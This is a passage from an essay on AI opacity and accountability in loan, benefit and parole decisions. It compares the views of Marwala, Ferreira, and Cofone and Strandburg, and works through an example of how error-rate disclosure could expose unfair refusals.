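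In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that democratic accountability and the rule of law both depend on decisions that people can question. AI can escape the limits on human reasoning that Simon described, but only by reasoning in ways that nobody can put into human terms. If an AI system refuses someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole and nobody can say why, that person has no meaningful way to appeal. A decision can therefore be statistically the best one available and still be unjust. Marwala grants that human institutions have always been opaque too, but thinks people can question and overturn a human judgement more easily than the output of a system that handles millions of cases a day.

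The applicant could show, without knowing anything about the model, that the late payment wasn't hers. A second loan officer could also review her file from scratch, so "no meaningful way to appeal" is too strong. The claim also depends on what Marwala would accept as an explanation. No bank could use a large network if someone had to trace the whole calculation, but many could if it were enough, as the CJEU suggested, to say which changes to her file would have changed the result.

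Ferreira takes the opposite view in *Inscrutable processes*, a paper for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. A child who avoids a hot stove because a parent said so is as safe as one who understands burns. Ferreira calls the first child's behaviour "mere conformity" and the second's "knowing conformity", and argues that mere conformity is often valuable. A society that insisted on understanding every process it relied on would have to give up many that work. Patients follow medical advice without the training to assess it, and a bank manager may follow an algorithm that sorts loan applications into risk categories even if nobody can explain how, as long as it reliably achieves a worthwhile aim, in this case lending to businesses that are likely to repay.

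Ferreira accepts that mere conformity is second-best. A manager who notices that the algorithm uses customer reviews won't know how much weight to give them in a case it hasn't assessed. Some institutions, possibly including courts, may also need people to understand the reasons for a decision. Ferreira doesn't excuse deliberate secrecy or people's choices about a system's data and aims.

The argument is more convincing for the manager than for the applicant. The manager uses the algorithm to pursue the bank's aims and can stop using it if too many borrowers default. The applicant has no such choice, and a process that works well for the bank overall may work badly for her. She can't reject the bank's decision the way a patient can reject a doctor's advice. She could try another bank, but that may not help if it buys its scores from the same agency.

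### What error rates would reveal

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) ask what the public would need to know to tell whether an institution is using a system in its own interest. They treat institutions that make consequential decisions as agents of the public, much as a manager is an agent of a company's owners, and an agent can have aims of its own. A bank that says disclosure would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system may be right, or it may be hiding poor work.

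One proposal is to start with information that reveals no secrets: how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 900 of them would repay. The bank's model refuses 180 of these 900 and approves five of the 100 who wouldn't repay. Its decisions are correct for 815 people, or 81.5 percent, but it turns away one in five reliable borrowers. The bank loses money on a bad loan, while much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, so the bank has a reason to tolerate this pattern even if the public wouldn't.

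Cofone and Strandburg argue that a lopsided pattern like this, or a large difference between groups, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. The institution could try to rebut that presumption, and might otherwise have to reveal the characteristics of its training data and the main choices in the system's design. A lender might have to disclose whether its model predicts repayment or profit, since someone who often pays late but always pays in the end may be profitable because of the fees. None of this requires anyone to trace the network's calculations. Different audiences could receive different information, so a regulator might see details that competitors don't.

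Lenders would have trouble estimating the 180 wrong refusals, because a bank learns which of its borrowers default but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to lend to a random sample of people with low scores, or find out how refused applicants handled loans from other banks. A regulator that wants error rates may therefore have to require such a test and decide who pays for the loans that go bad.

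Marwala would give the refused applicant a reason she can understand and someone who has to answer her objection. Ferreira's argument supports giving her evidence that the scoring works and making people responsible for its design. Cofone and Strandburg would let her, or an organisation acting for her, see whether the bank wrongly refuses people like her more often than others.

Whether an explanation of one decision or data on many decisions would help a person depends on what went wrong. If an agency has recorded somebody else's late payment against an applicant's name, an explanation can expose the mistake, while an error rate for thousands of applicants can't. If the model underrates everyone who is self-employed, the explanation she gets may contain nothing false, and only a comparison across many applicants will show the fault. Robodebt had a systematic fault of this kind, but for years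 its victims had only remedies suited to individual mistakes. An institution that wants people to accept its decisions as legitimate therefore has good reason to provide both kinds of information. Public authorities have the strongest reason, because someone who is refused a benefit or parole can't apply to a different authority.
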